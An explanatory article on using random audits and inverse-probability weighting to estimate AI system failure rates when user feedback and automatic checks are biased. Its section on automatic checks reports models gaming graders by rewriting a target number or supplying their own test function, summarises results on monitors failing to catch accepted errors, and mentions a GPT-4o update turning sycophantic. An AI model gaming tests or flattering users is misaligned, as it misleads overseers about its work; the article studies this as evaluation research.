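# Random audits as a remedy for feedback that is missing not at random

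## Feedback whose absence depends on the outcome

A random audit is a thorough check of a case chosen at random, with a probability fixed and recorded beforehand. Since the 1940s, survey statisticians have followed up random samples of people who did not reply. Developers of an AI system can use the same method to learn how well it works when they receive feedback on only some of its work and the chance of receiving it depends on how well the system did.

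An episode is one complete attempt at a task by the system, such as an answer, a conversation, or a long run in which an AI agent edits code or books a trip. The outcome of an episode is how good it really was, as a trusted check would show. Ordinary feedback means labels that arrive without such a check, like thumbs-up ratings, thank-yous and complaints. An audit is the trusted check, for example a doctor comparing a medical answer with the literature or an engineer running the agent's code on new inputs. Audits cost too much to run on every episode, so developers rely on ordinary feedback.

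Users of AI assistants give little feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. When they had a language model judge the tone of what the developers typed next, it rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training language models from user conversations, found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave.

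Missing feedback is mainly a problem when the people who comment had different outcomes from the people who stay silent. If a random 1% of users left a rating, the average of those ratings would be imprecise but unbiased.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 episodes fail. In 600 of the failures the problem is visible, such as when the code crashes or the agent books the wrong date. The other 400 are hidden, meaning users rarely notice anything wrong. Suppose also that every comment is honest and correct, so the only distortion comes from who writes one.

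| | Episodes | Chance of a comment | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Hidden failures | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Successes | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| All episodes | 10,000 | | 634 |

Someone who reads only the comments counts 184 failures among 634 episodes and concludes that the system fails 29% of the time, almost three times the true rate of 10%. Only 4 of the 184 reported failures (about 2%) are hidden ones, although hidden failures make up 40% of the total, so the comments leave out nearly all of them. More comments wouldn't help, because with a million episodes and the same habits among users, the developer would arrive at the same 29% with more confidence.

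The numbers in the example are invented, but the share of failures that draw no comment, 816 of 1,000, is about right. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. However, most of the conversations contain only one user message, which leaves the user no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations the figure drops to 50%. The paper also replayed 2,000 single prompts on newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but it is hard to conclude much from their invisibility because a replay has no user who could object.

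The average rating can be far off. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to user feedback but 83% after correction. The 83% is itself a reconstruction, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the paper's simulations, which used GPT-4 scores in place of the truth, the plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points.

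Real feedback is worse than the example in one respect, because comments can be wrong. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be happy with a plausible answer that contains a subtle mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found above-average thumbs-up rates where the conversation could distort the user's beliefs or take value-laden decisions out of the user's hands.

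### Rubin's three cases

Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps.

Let Y be the outcome of an episode, and let X be everything the developer records about every episode, such as the product, the topic and the length of the conversation. Let R equal 1 if the developer observes the outcome and 0 if it is missing. Then P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the probability that the developer observes the outcome of an episode with record X and outcome Y.

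Outcomes are **missing completely at random** when this probability is the same for every episode:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

If every user leaves an accurate rating and a faulty server deletes one in ten regardless of the rating, the developer loses some data, but the remaining ratings are still a fair sample. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives an everyday example, a weighing scale whose batteries run out.

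Outcomes are **missing at random** when the probability may vary with the record but, once the record is fixed, does not vary with the outcome:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose a company runs a coding tool and a travel planner, with 5,000 episodes each. Users rate 20% of the coding episodes and 2% of the travel episodes, and within each product, whether they rate an episode doesn't depend on how it went. If coding fails 16% of the time and travel 4%, the pooled ratings will contain 164 failures in 1,100, or about 15%, while the true rate is 10%. The developer can easily correct this error because she knows which product each rating came from. She can estimate the two failure rates separately and average them in proportion to traffic, which gives 10%.

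The name is unfortunate, since the gaps in that example are not random in the everyday sense. The term means that once the record is known, the absence of feedback gives no further information about quality. In *Missing data*, Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain that among cases with the same record, the missing values follow the same distribution as the observed ones.

Outcomes are **missing not at random** when P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y after the analyst has fixed X. The 10,000 episodes fit this definition because the chance of a comment is 30% for a visible failure, 1% for a hidden one and 5% for a success, and the log has no field that distinguishes the three. Morandi and Viswanathan describe user ratings of language models as missing not at random, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond than satisfied ones. In the example, the comment rate is 18.4% for failures overall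 and 5% for successes.

The dependence can also run the other way. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) describe a patient who skips a follow-up questionnaire because the symptoms have got worse, so the worst results go unrecorded. Sometimes both directions are plausible for the same data. In *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) consider people who have had weight-loss surgery. Those who do badly might see their doctors more often and leave fuller records, or they might drop out and seek care elsewhere. The records alone cannot show which happened, and Carpenter and Smuk note that the recorded data can never definitively separate "missing at random" from "missing not at random".

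Usage has changed slightly since Rubin's 1976 paper. The paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random", as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, and Rubin's condition for data to be missing at random concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, and the equations above use this later version.

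### What a random audit finds

Suppose the developer now audits 5% of the 10,000 episodes, selected by a random number generator independently of everything about them. She should expect about 500 audits, containing 30 visible failures, 20 hidden failures and 450 successes. Every episode had a one in twenty chance of being audited, so each audited episode represents twenty. That gives 30 × 20 = 600 visible failures and 20 × 20 = 400 hidden ones, and a failure rate of 10%. These are expected values, so one draw might contain 15 hidden failures and another 24, with the amount of variation depending on the number of audits. Even so, 500 audits would find about 20 hidden failures, compared with 4 in the 634 comments.

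This calculation does not depend on users' habits. The outcomes of the roughly 9,500 unaudited episodes are missing from the audit data only because the lottery did not select those episodes, so within those data they are missing completely at random.

Counting each audited episode as one divided by its audit probability has a name, inverse-probability weighting, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, credit it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). In symbols, let N be the number of episodes and pᵢ the audit probability of episode i. Let Fᵢ equal 1 if the episode failed and Aᵢ equal 1 if the developer audited it, with 0 otherwise in both cases. The estimated failure rate is

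(1/N) × Σ AᵢFᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum runs over all N episodes. A failed episode adds 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly one.

The audit probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the developer audits half of the 184 episodes that drew a complaint and 5% of the remaining 9,816. From the complaints she expects 90 visible failures and 2 hidden ones, each with a weight of 2. From the rest she expects 21 visible failures and 19.8 hidden ones, each with a weight of 20. Visible failures then come to 180 + 420 = 600 and hidden ones to 4 + 396 = 400, as before. Without the weights, she would put the failure rate near 23% and the hidden share near 16%. The unaudited outcomes are now missing at random, but not completely at random, because the audit probability depends on whether there was a complaint, which is recorded for every episode.

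The same arithmetic could correct the comment counts if anybody knew the right rates. Dividing 180 by 0.30, 4 by 0.01 and 450 by 0.05 gives 600, 400 and 9,000. But to learn that only 1% of hidden failures draw a comment, somebody would first have to find the hidden failures that nobody commented on. In an audit, the developer sets the probability herself, so she already knows it.

Asking randomly chosen users for a rating does not replace a random audit, because users can decline to answer. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, sometimes asks users how the session is going. Anthropic's documentation explains how to set the probability that this prompt appears, and it lists "Dismiss" among the possible responses. If users whose sessions went badly dismiss the prompt more or less often than others, the answers are not a random sample of sessions, even if the prompt is shown at random.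 An auditor examines the selected episode whether or not its user answers.

### Automatic checks leave the same gap

Many developers score every episode automatically. They run the system's code against a set of tests, or they use a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. No scores are missing, but some can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an arithmetic puzzle in which a model learned to rewrite the target number in its own solution file so that the supplied test passed. In a set of programming problems, a model supplied its own test function, which the grader ran. An episode that passes the automatic check but would fail an audit is an accepted error, which several papers call a hack.

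*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, so only a rejection establishes whether a response was correct. Suppose a set of tests catches all 600 visible failures in the running example and none of the 400 hidden ones. The tests accept the other 9,400 episodes, giving a measured failure rate of 6%. The log then holds 10,000 verdicts but only 600 known outcomes, all failures.

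This gap is in one way harder to close than the gap in the comments. A few hidden failures did draw a comment, but the true outcome of an accepted episode has zero chance of being observed, and weighting can't make up for cases that never appear. (These outcomes count as missing at random by Rubin's definition, since the recorded verdict explains every gap, but that doesn't help when no accepted episode has a known outcome.) Auditing a random 5% of the accepted episodes makes that chance positive. The developer should expect to audit 470 episodes and find 20 accepted errors. Weighting each of those errors by 20 recovers the missing 400.

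Training on such labels changes the system as well as the estimate. Users give hidden failures almost no penalty, and the check gives full reward to the errors it accepts, so the system can learn to produce more of both. Moya and colleagues derive conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have helped make an update to GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree.

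## What the feedback record cannot show, and what a random audit adds

The worked example left the developer with 184 complaints, 450 positive comments and 9,366 episodes on which nobody commented. The true failure rate was 10%. She cannot get that figure from the comments, however cleverly she analyses them, because very different failure rates could have given her the same comments. Here is the example again, with visible and hidden failures added together:

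| | Episodes | Chance of a comment | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 18.4% | 184 |
| Successes | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |

And here is a much worse system, whose users comment less when things go wrong:

| | Episodes | Chance of a comment | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4,000 | 4.6% | 184 |
| Successes | 6,000 | 7.5% | 450 |

The second system fails 40% of the time, but the developer sees the same record. This could realistically happen if most failures are subtle mistakes in plausible answers, since few users will notice them and happy users may well comment more often than unhappy ones.

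In symbols, let f be the failure rate, a the chance that a failure draws a comment, and b the chance that a success does. The record gives her two equations:

f × a = 0.0184

(1 − f) × b = 0.045

There are three unknowns, so she can pick almost any failure rate and find values of a and b to fit it. Statisticians say f is not identifiable from this record. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about systems that learn by trying actions: when outcomes go missing, nobody can estimate an action's average reward without bias unless they make further assumptions.

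Logging more about each episode helps only if the extra fields explain who comments. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to judge a new decision rule from logs collected under an old one. It shows that standard estimates stay unbiased if the recorded history explains which data are missing, but can be biased otherwise. In the paper's example, if people rate only the films they enjoy, comedy and horror can both end up with only five-star ratings, and a recommender that relies on those ratings will treat the genres as equally popular.

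### When a cheap check scores everything

An automatic check is easy enough to run on every episode, but Moya and colleagues prove that the errors it accepts can stay hidden in the resulting record. This holds even when the record contains every prompt, response and verdict, plus the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients throughout training, and lacks only information about correctness from another source.

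The first result is about detection. Imagine two training runs with the same starting model, the same check and the same random numbers. In one run every accepted response is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Both runs begin with the same prompt, so the model gives the same response, the check returns the same verdict, and training makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two runs leave identical records. A monitor that reads only the record has to raise the alarm in both runs or in neither. Its chance of catching accepted errors therefore equals its chance of a false alarm when there are none.

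Even if the developer knows that some accepted responses are errors, the feedback record can't guarantee that a monitor will identify them more accurately than a coin toss. For any labelling of the accepted responses that includes both correct responses and errors, swapping all the labels leaves the record unchanged. Each of the monitor's guesses is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor is wrong at least half the time.

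The third result rules out any guarantee that a method using only the record can suppress accepted errors without finding them, for instance by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point. An adjustment to training that makes errors rarer under the first labelling makes correct responses rarer under the swapped one, and such a method can't determine which labelling is true. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it may still move in the wrong direction. Moya and colleagues give a small example in which the model has already learned to favour the correct one of two accepted answers, and the penalty pulls it back towards the error.

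These are worst-case results, and they depend on the very permissive assumption that any accepted response might be the wrong one, whatever it says. A programmer who sees a solution overwrite its own test file knows that something is wrong, and a monitor with the same knowledge would often be right. Moya and colleagues accept that their results do not imply that every monitor fails on every task, and that knowledge of what the task requires can exclude one of the two labellings. But such knowledge comes from outside the record, and a developer who relies on it still has to find out how often it is right.

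### Learning from the rewards that arrive

A wrong estimate does more harm when a system acts on it. *Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback* (Palomba, 2025) studies bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the rewards. The upper confidence bound algorithm, a popular method, keeps an average reward for each action, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. If rewards go missing for reasons unrelated to their size, the algorithm learns more slowly but still finds the best action. If the chance that a reward is missing depends on its size, the algorithm can settle on a worse action.

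Palomba simulated two actions with true average rewards of 0.5 and 1. The algorithm observed the reward on only 25% of its tries of the worse action, against 90% for the better one. High rewards were more likely to be observed for both actions, but the selection was much stricter for the worse action, so its observed rewards averaged 1.16, against 1.08 for the better one. After 5,000 rounds the algorithm chose the better action only about a quarter of the time, and Palomba expects that share to fall slowly towards zero as the rounds continue.

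His remedy is to estimate from recorded features how likely each reward was to appear, and to use those estimates to correct the averages. The corrected algorithm soon picked the right action nearly every time. However, the simulation included a recorded feature that fully explained the link between a reward's size and whether it appeared, so the rewards were, in Rubin's terms, missing at random given that feature. The developer in the running example has no field that separates hidden failures from successes, so this correction would not help her.

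### Assumptions in place of audits

Without audits, her most cautious option is to report a range. The failure rate is 1.84% if all 9,366 silent episodes succeeded and 95.5% if they all failed. This range is valid but so wide that it is nearly useless. Levis and colleagues cite Manski (1990) for the use of such bounds with missing data.

Assumptions can narrow the bounds on the failure rate. Suppose the developer assumes that failures draw comments at least as often as successes do. The failure rate then can't exceed 29%, the share of complaints among all comments. If she also assumes that failures draw comments at most ten times as often, it can't be below 3.9%. This range is more useful, but her assumptions rule out systems like the one in the second table, and nothing in her data justifies ruling them out.

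A more ambitious approach uses a shadow variable. This is something in the log that is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is fixed, has no further connection with whether anybody reported it. Suppose a coding tool records whether the user deleted the generated code within a week. Among the episodes with comments, users deleted the code after 60% of failures and 10% of successes. Across all 10,000 episodes they deleted it 15% of the time. If silent users delete code at the same rates as users who comment, the failure rate must satisfy

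0.60 × f + 0.10 × (1 − f) = 0.15

which gives f = 10%, the right answer, without a single audit.

Wei and colleagues develop this idea for decisions made in sequence, such as a course of medical treatment, and use the next recorded state as the shadow variable. When a patient's quality-of-life score is missing, for example, the next set of laboratory results may still say something about it. From the steps with recorded rewards, they learn a function of the current state, the action and the next state whose average matches the reward, and they use it to fill in the missing rewards. They need the next state to carry information about the reward and to have no link to the gap once the current state, action and reward are fixed. Every possible reward must also have some chance of being recorded. Finally, the next state must respond differently enough to different rewards for the equations to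 have a unique solution. (In the coding example, equal deletion rates after failures and successes would make f drop out of the equation.)

In simulations with about 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, the method had the smallest error of the five they compared. They also hid between 20% and 80% of the rewards in hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, and the method again came closest to the estimate based on complete data. The hospital test may have favored the method, though, because the reward was the improvement in an organ failure score that was also part of the patient's recorded state. This made the next state an unusually good guide to the missing reward.

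The weak point is the claim that the shadow variable is unrelated to whether feedback is missing once the outcome is fixed. In the deleted-code example, users might delete the code after 60% of visible failures but only 10% of hidden ones, since they don't know that anything is wrong. Deletions would then follow 360 visible failures, 40 hidden ones and 900 successes, or 13% of all episodes. Nearly all the failures with comments are visible, so their deletion rate is still about 59%, and the same calculation now gives a failure rate of 6.1%, which misses almost all the hidden failures. Noticing a problem makes users more likely both to complain and to delete the code, so both signals tend to miss hidden failures. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded influences on which feedback is missing can violate their assumptions and bias the result.

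Another option is to assume something about the users. Morandi and Viswanathan, both at Cisco, tested this in a simulation built on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several model answers each. They took 20,000 answers, counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it 7 or more out of 10, and grouped the prompts by topic. They left out about half the answers because they fitted no topic. For the rest, they simulated users who sometimes left a rating, with dissatisfied users more likely to do so. They then tried to estimate the true share of good answers, about 62%, from the ratings alone.

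In their main setting, a dissatisfied user could be up to ten times as likely to respond as a satisfied one. The plain average of the ratings put quality at 26%, 36 points too low. Four statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates missed by 22 to 33 points, one of them by guessing too high. The fifth model started from rough knowledge of the feedback channel, namely that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. It estimated 55%, an error of just under 8 points. The paper then varied the strength of the bias:

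| Largest response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Error of the plain average | Error of the informed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

(The paper's abstract gives 25 points as the smallest error of the plain average, but its detailed results give 2.5.)

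An error of 4 to 13 points is a big improvement when the bias is strong. But when dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the informed model did worse than the plain average, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. The test also favoured the informed model, which assumed a 7% response rate for satisfied users, the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range the simulation drew from. Even so, its 95% interval in the main setting was wide, running from 38% to 72%. The interval did contain the true value in all 50 repetitions.

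A good fit to the ratings does not prove that a model is accurate, so a developer cannot rely on fit alone to choose among such models. Of the four models compared in the paper, one fitted clearly worse than the rest, but two of the vague models predicted the observed ratings about as well as the informed one and still missed the true quality by 26 points or more. This is the same problem as with the two tables. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged, if one is available. An audit can supply such a set, and if the developer draws it at random, she can estimate the failure rate from it directly.

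### Why known probabilities are enough

The case for weighting needs only averages. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of episode i, which can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or any numerical score. The audit probability pᵢ may depend on anything the developer recorded before the draw. With Aᵢ marking the audited episodes as before, her estimate of the average outcome over N episodes is

M = (1/N) × Σ AᵢYᵢ / pᵢ

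We can treat the episodes and their outcomes as fixed because they have already happened. The only thing still undecided is which episodes the lottery will draw.

Now take a single episode. With probability pᵢ the developer audits it and adds Yᵢ / pᵢ to the sum. With probability 1 − pᵢ she doesn't, and adds nothing. On average the episode adds

pᵢ × (Yᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = Yᵢ

which is its true outcome.

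The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so over all possible lotteries the average of M is

(1/N) × Σ Yᵢ

This is the true mean for the N episodes. The step holds even when the draws depend on each other, so the developer can draw exactly 500 of the 10,000 episodes instead of tossing a weighted coin for each one. If the 10,000 episodes are a fair sample of the system's traffic, averaging again over which episodes arrived gives the true mean for the traffic.

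This argument doesn't use users' comments, and the developer doesn't need a model of which episodes fail. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that if an analyst adds predictions of the outcomes in a suitable way, the estimate stays right even when the predictions are wrong, as long as the observation probabilities are correct. Moya and colleagues use the same weights to estimate the direction in which training should move a model to make accepted errors less likely.

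A single estimate can still be well off, particularly when some audit probabilities are small and the weights therefore large.

The audit does not repair the ordinary feedback. In the notation used for Rubin's definitions, P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y, so the comments are as missing not at random as they ever were. What the developer has gained is a second way of observing outcomes, running alongside the first, for which

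P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X)

This holds because her random number generator uses only the record, not the outcome. If she follows the design as planned, the audited outcomes are missing at random by design, and nobody has to argue that the assumption is plausible.

The audits also let her measure the bias in the comments. If she estimates from the audits that there were 1,000 failures, and she has 184 complaints, then about 18% of failures draw a complaint. She could not have calculated this rate from the comments alone, and it distinguishes the two systems in the tables.

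### Auditing only the silent episodes

If comments are reliable, auditing the episodes that have them wastes money. The developer can accept those outcomes and audit a random subset of the other episodes. Statisticians call this double sampling. Levis and colleagues set out what this method requires in a paper about comparing treatments using incomplete medical records. Their setting also involves the choice of treatment, which I leave aside, but their result about missing outcomes applies directly here.

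They make two assumptions. Among the cases with a missing outcome, and for a given record, whether the researchers obtain the outcome at the second attempt must not depend on what that outcome is:

P(A = 1 | X, Y, R = 0) = P(A = 1 | X, R = 0)

And every such case must have at least some minimum chance of being included:

P(A = 1 | X, R = 0) ≥ ε, for some ε greater than zero

They assume nothing about why the outcomes went missing in the first place.

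The proof is short. For any given record X, the episodes fall into two groups. The developer already knows the outcomes of the group with feedback. For the silent group, the first assumption means that the audited episodes have the same distribution of outcomes as the unaudited ones, and the second guarantees that there will be audited episodes to learn from. She can therefore put the two groups together:

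average outcome = P(R = 1 | X) × (average with feedback) + P(R = 0 | X) × (average among audited silent episodes)

In the running example, the 9,366 silent episodes contain 816 failures. Auditing 5% of them takes about 468 audits and should find about 41 failures, each of which counts as 20 in the estimate. On average, this gives an estimate of 816 failures among the silent episodes, and adding the 184 reported ones gives 1,000. Auditing only the silent episodes saves just 32 or so audits compared with auditing 5% of all episodes, because so few users comment. The saving would be much larger for a product that gets feedback on half its episodes.

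Levis and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data in which about 80% of outcomes were missing at first and the follow-up recovered about 11% of those. With correctly specified models, the double-sampling estimate was unbiased whether or not the initial missingness depended on the outcome. Analyses without the follow-up were substantially biased once that dependence was moderate.

The follow-up also lets the developer test whether the original feedback was missing at random, which she could not do with the original data alone. In the example, the failure rate is 29% among episodes with comments and 8.7% among those without. If she sees such a difference among episodes with the same record, she knows that the comments are a biased sample. Levis and colleagues simulated an analyst who finds no clear difference and then switches to a method that assumes the data were missing at random.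 The resulting confidence intervals tended to be too narrow because they did not account for the uncertainty in the choice of method.

Double sampling also relies on the ordinary feedback being accurate. If some users praise wrong answers, those errors enter the estimate, so the developer has to audit a share of the commented episodes too.

### How the guarantee fails in practice

The proof relies on a few assumptions about the audit, and each can easily fail. The examples below all use 10,000 episodes with 600 visible and 400 hidden failures, and a lottery that selects 5% of episodes for audit.

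Every episode needs an audit probability above zero, a requirement known as positivity. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes are long agent runs, which reviewers find too tedious to check, and that these contain 400 of the 1,000 failures. The developer excludes them from the audit and randomly audits 5% of the other 8,000. She should find 30 failures, which represent 600, and if she divides by all 10,000 episodes she reports a failure rate of 6%. If she divides by 8,000 she gets 7.5%, which is correct for the shorter episodes but not for the long runs, where the rate is 20%. Auditing more of the short episodes won't show her how often the long runs fail. She could give a range for the overall rate, from 6% if every long run succeeded to 26% if they all failed. Auditing even 2% of the long runs would be better, because about 40 audits should find 8 failures, each with a weight of 50,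 which account for the missing 400.

Giving long runs a very small chance of an audit doesn't solve the problem in practice. If each long run has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the estimate is unbiased, but in most lotteries the developer will draw no long runs and report a failure rate of about 6%. In roughly one lottery in 25, she will draw a long run that failed, count it as 10,000 failures, and report a rate above 100%.

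The recorded probabilities also have to be the real ones. If an engineer finds 20 interesting failures and adds them to the audit queue by hand, the software might log them with the standard probability of 5%. The random draw alone would be expected to produce 50 failures. The extra 20 bring the total to 70, each with a weight of 20, and raise the estimated failure rate from 10% to 14%. Nobody is likely to notice from the totals, because 520 audits instead of 500 is well within the normal variation when each episode has its own 5% draw. The engineer should investigate the 20 failures, but the estimate should include only those that the random draw would have selected anyway.

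In general, if the true probability of follow-up is p and the log records q, an episode contributes on average p/q times its outcome instead of the outcome itself. When the analyst also uses predicted outcomes, the bias formula that Levis and colleagues derive multiplies the error in the follow-up probabilities by the error in the predictions. Wrong probabilities therefore do little harm if the predictions are good, but a developer who fears hidden failures probably shouldn't count on good predictions.

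Audits that reviewers start but don't finish can also distort the estimate. Of the 500 episodes drawn, about 20 are hidden failures, and these may well be the hardest to judge. Suppose reviewers give up on half of them and finish everything else. The developer then has 490 results with 40 failures, a rate of about 8%, and the estimated number of hidden failures drops from 400 to about 200. The episodes were drawn at random, but the audit results are again missing not at random, for much the same reason as the missing comments.

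Levis and colleagues allow for this by setting their second-stage indicator to 1 only when a case was selected and the researchers obtained the outcome. They point out that people can refuse a telephone survey, while a review of existing charts needs nobody's cooperation. If some audits remain unfinished, the developer can still calculate useful bounds. Counting the 10 abandoned audits first as successes and then as failures gives a range of 8% to 10%, compared with 1.84% to 95.5% from the comments.

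The system must also behave the same way whether or not the lottery has selected an episode for audit, because otherwise the audited outcomes would not represent the unaudited ones.

Finally, the audit has to measure the outcome that the developer cares about, because random selection doesn't correct a poor measurement. If the auditor reruns the original tests, he will find the 30 visible failures and none of the 20 hidden ones, and the weighted estimate will be 6%, the same as without the audit. The same concern applies when a language model does the auditing. Morandi and Viswanathan, who used GPT-4's scores as their ground truth, warn that such judges have known biases towards longer answers, certain positions in a comparison, and their own output.

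Errors in both directions can also cancel out and make a poor audit look accurate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the auditor catches 80% of real failures but wrongly fails 4% of successes. In 500 audits, he reports 40 real failures and 18 false ones, for an estimated rate of 11.6%. The estimate is close, but almost a third of the reported failures are mistakes, and a developer who trained the system on those labels would penalise good work.

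## How many audits are needed: variance and cost

A random audit gives the right failure rate on average, but the developer draws only one random sample, so her estimate will be off by some amount. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. If the audits find a reasonable number of failures, the estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time.

### The variance of a weighted estimate

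The standard error is the square root of the variance, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the developer audits each of N episodes with the same probability p, using a separate draw for each. An episode with outcome Y adds Z = AY/p to the sum, where A is 1 if she audits it and 0 if she doesn't. The average of Z is the average of Y, as the previous section showed. For the average of Z², note that A² is the same as A, whose average is p:

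E(Z²) = p × E(Y²) / p² = E(Y²) / p

Subtracting the squared average gives the variance of one term:

Var(Z) = E(Y²) / p − [E(Y)]² = Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) × E(Y²)

The estimate M averages N such terms, so

Var(M) = [Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) × E(Y²)] / N

In the running example, a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, so E(Y²) = 0.1 and Var(Y) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With p = 5%, the factor (1 − p)/p is 19. The variance is (0.09 + 1.9)/10,000 = 0.000199, and the standard error is 1.41 percentage points.

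Almost all of this error comes from the random choice of which episodes to audit. The 0.09 reflects chance in which episodes arrived, and it would remain even if the developer audited all of them. Horvitz and Thompson, who published the weighted estimate in 1952, treated the population as fixed. A developer who cares only about these 10,000 episodes, not future traffic, can do the same and drop the 0.09, but the standard error only falls to 1.38 points.

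She can remove some of the lottery's noise for free. With a separate 5% draw for each episode, she will audit 500 on average, but anything from about 457 to 543 is normal. Suppose she draws 530 and 53 of them fail. The formula for M gives 53 × 20 / 10,000 = 10.6%, although exactly 10% of the audited episodes failed. If she divides by the sum of the weights, 530 × 20 = 10,600, she gets 10%. The variance is then about

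Var(Y) / (Np)

or 0.09/500, for a standard error of 1.34 points. Drawing exactly 500 episodes has the same effect. (With unequal audit probabilities, dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a slight bias, which fades as the audits accumulate.)

### From precision to a bill

In the last formula N appears only as part of Np, the expected number of audits. This means that 500 audits measure a 10% failure rate equally well for a product with 10,000 episodes or 10 million, although the audit rate is 5% in one case and 0.005% in the other. To find the rate she needs, the developer picks a standard error s and solves for p:

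p = Var(Y) / (N × s²)

The total cost is the number of audits multiplied by the price of each. For example, an audit would cost $50 if it took half an hour from a specialist who charges $100 an hour.

| Audits | Standard error | 95% range around a true rate of 10% | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.7 points | 4.7% to 15.3% | $6,250 |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7.4% to 12.6% | $25,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 8.7% to 11.3% | $100,000 |
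| 8,000 | 0.3 points | 9.3% to 10.7% | $400,000 |

Halving the error quadruples the cost. Spending $25,000 is probably enough for many purposes, since a developer who believed the 29% failure rate suggested by the comments would learn that the true rate is near 10%.

Finer questions cost more. If the company sells twenty products and wants the same precision for each, it needs 500 audits per product, or $500,000 in total. Comparing two versions of a system is expensive too. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the usual formula for the number of labels per group,

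n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂)] / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. A developer who wants to confirm that an update has cut failures from 10% to 8% therefore needs about 3,200 audits of each version, at a cost of $320,000.

Running both versions on the same prompts usually lowers this figure, because some prompts are hard for any system and their difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured the effect in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using six sets of human-scored machine translations. Judging the two systems on separate texts raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

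### Adding a prediction

Audits are expensive partly because the plain estimate ignores everything else the developer knows. Suppose she has a prediction m for every episode, such as the verdict of an automatic test or a reward model's estimate of the chance of failure. She can average the predictions over all N episodes and use the audits only to correct them:

(1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)/pᵢ]

This is the augmented estimate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces its form to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976.

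Suppose a language model reviews the 10,000 episodes and flags 780 as failures. It catches 740 of the 1,000 real failures, misses 260, and wrongly flags 40 successes. Its flags alone would give a failure rate of 7.8%. In 500 random audits, the developer should find 13 of the missed failures and 2 of the false alarms, a net of 11 missed failures. Each audit represents 20 episodes, so the developer adds 11 × 20 = 220 to the 780 flagged and gets the correct total of 1,000.

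The variance comes from the same steps as before, with the prediction error Y − m in place of Y in the lottery's share:

[Var(Y) + ((1 − p)/p) × E((Y − m)²)] / N

The reviewing model is wrong on 300 episodes in 10,000, so its mean squared error is 0.03. The variance is (0.09 + 19 × 0.03)/10,000, and the standard error is 0.81 points. Without the model's predictions, she would need about 1,360 audits to reach the same precision, which would cost $68,000 instead of $25,000.

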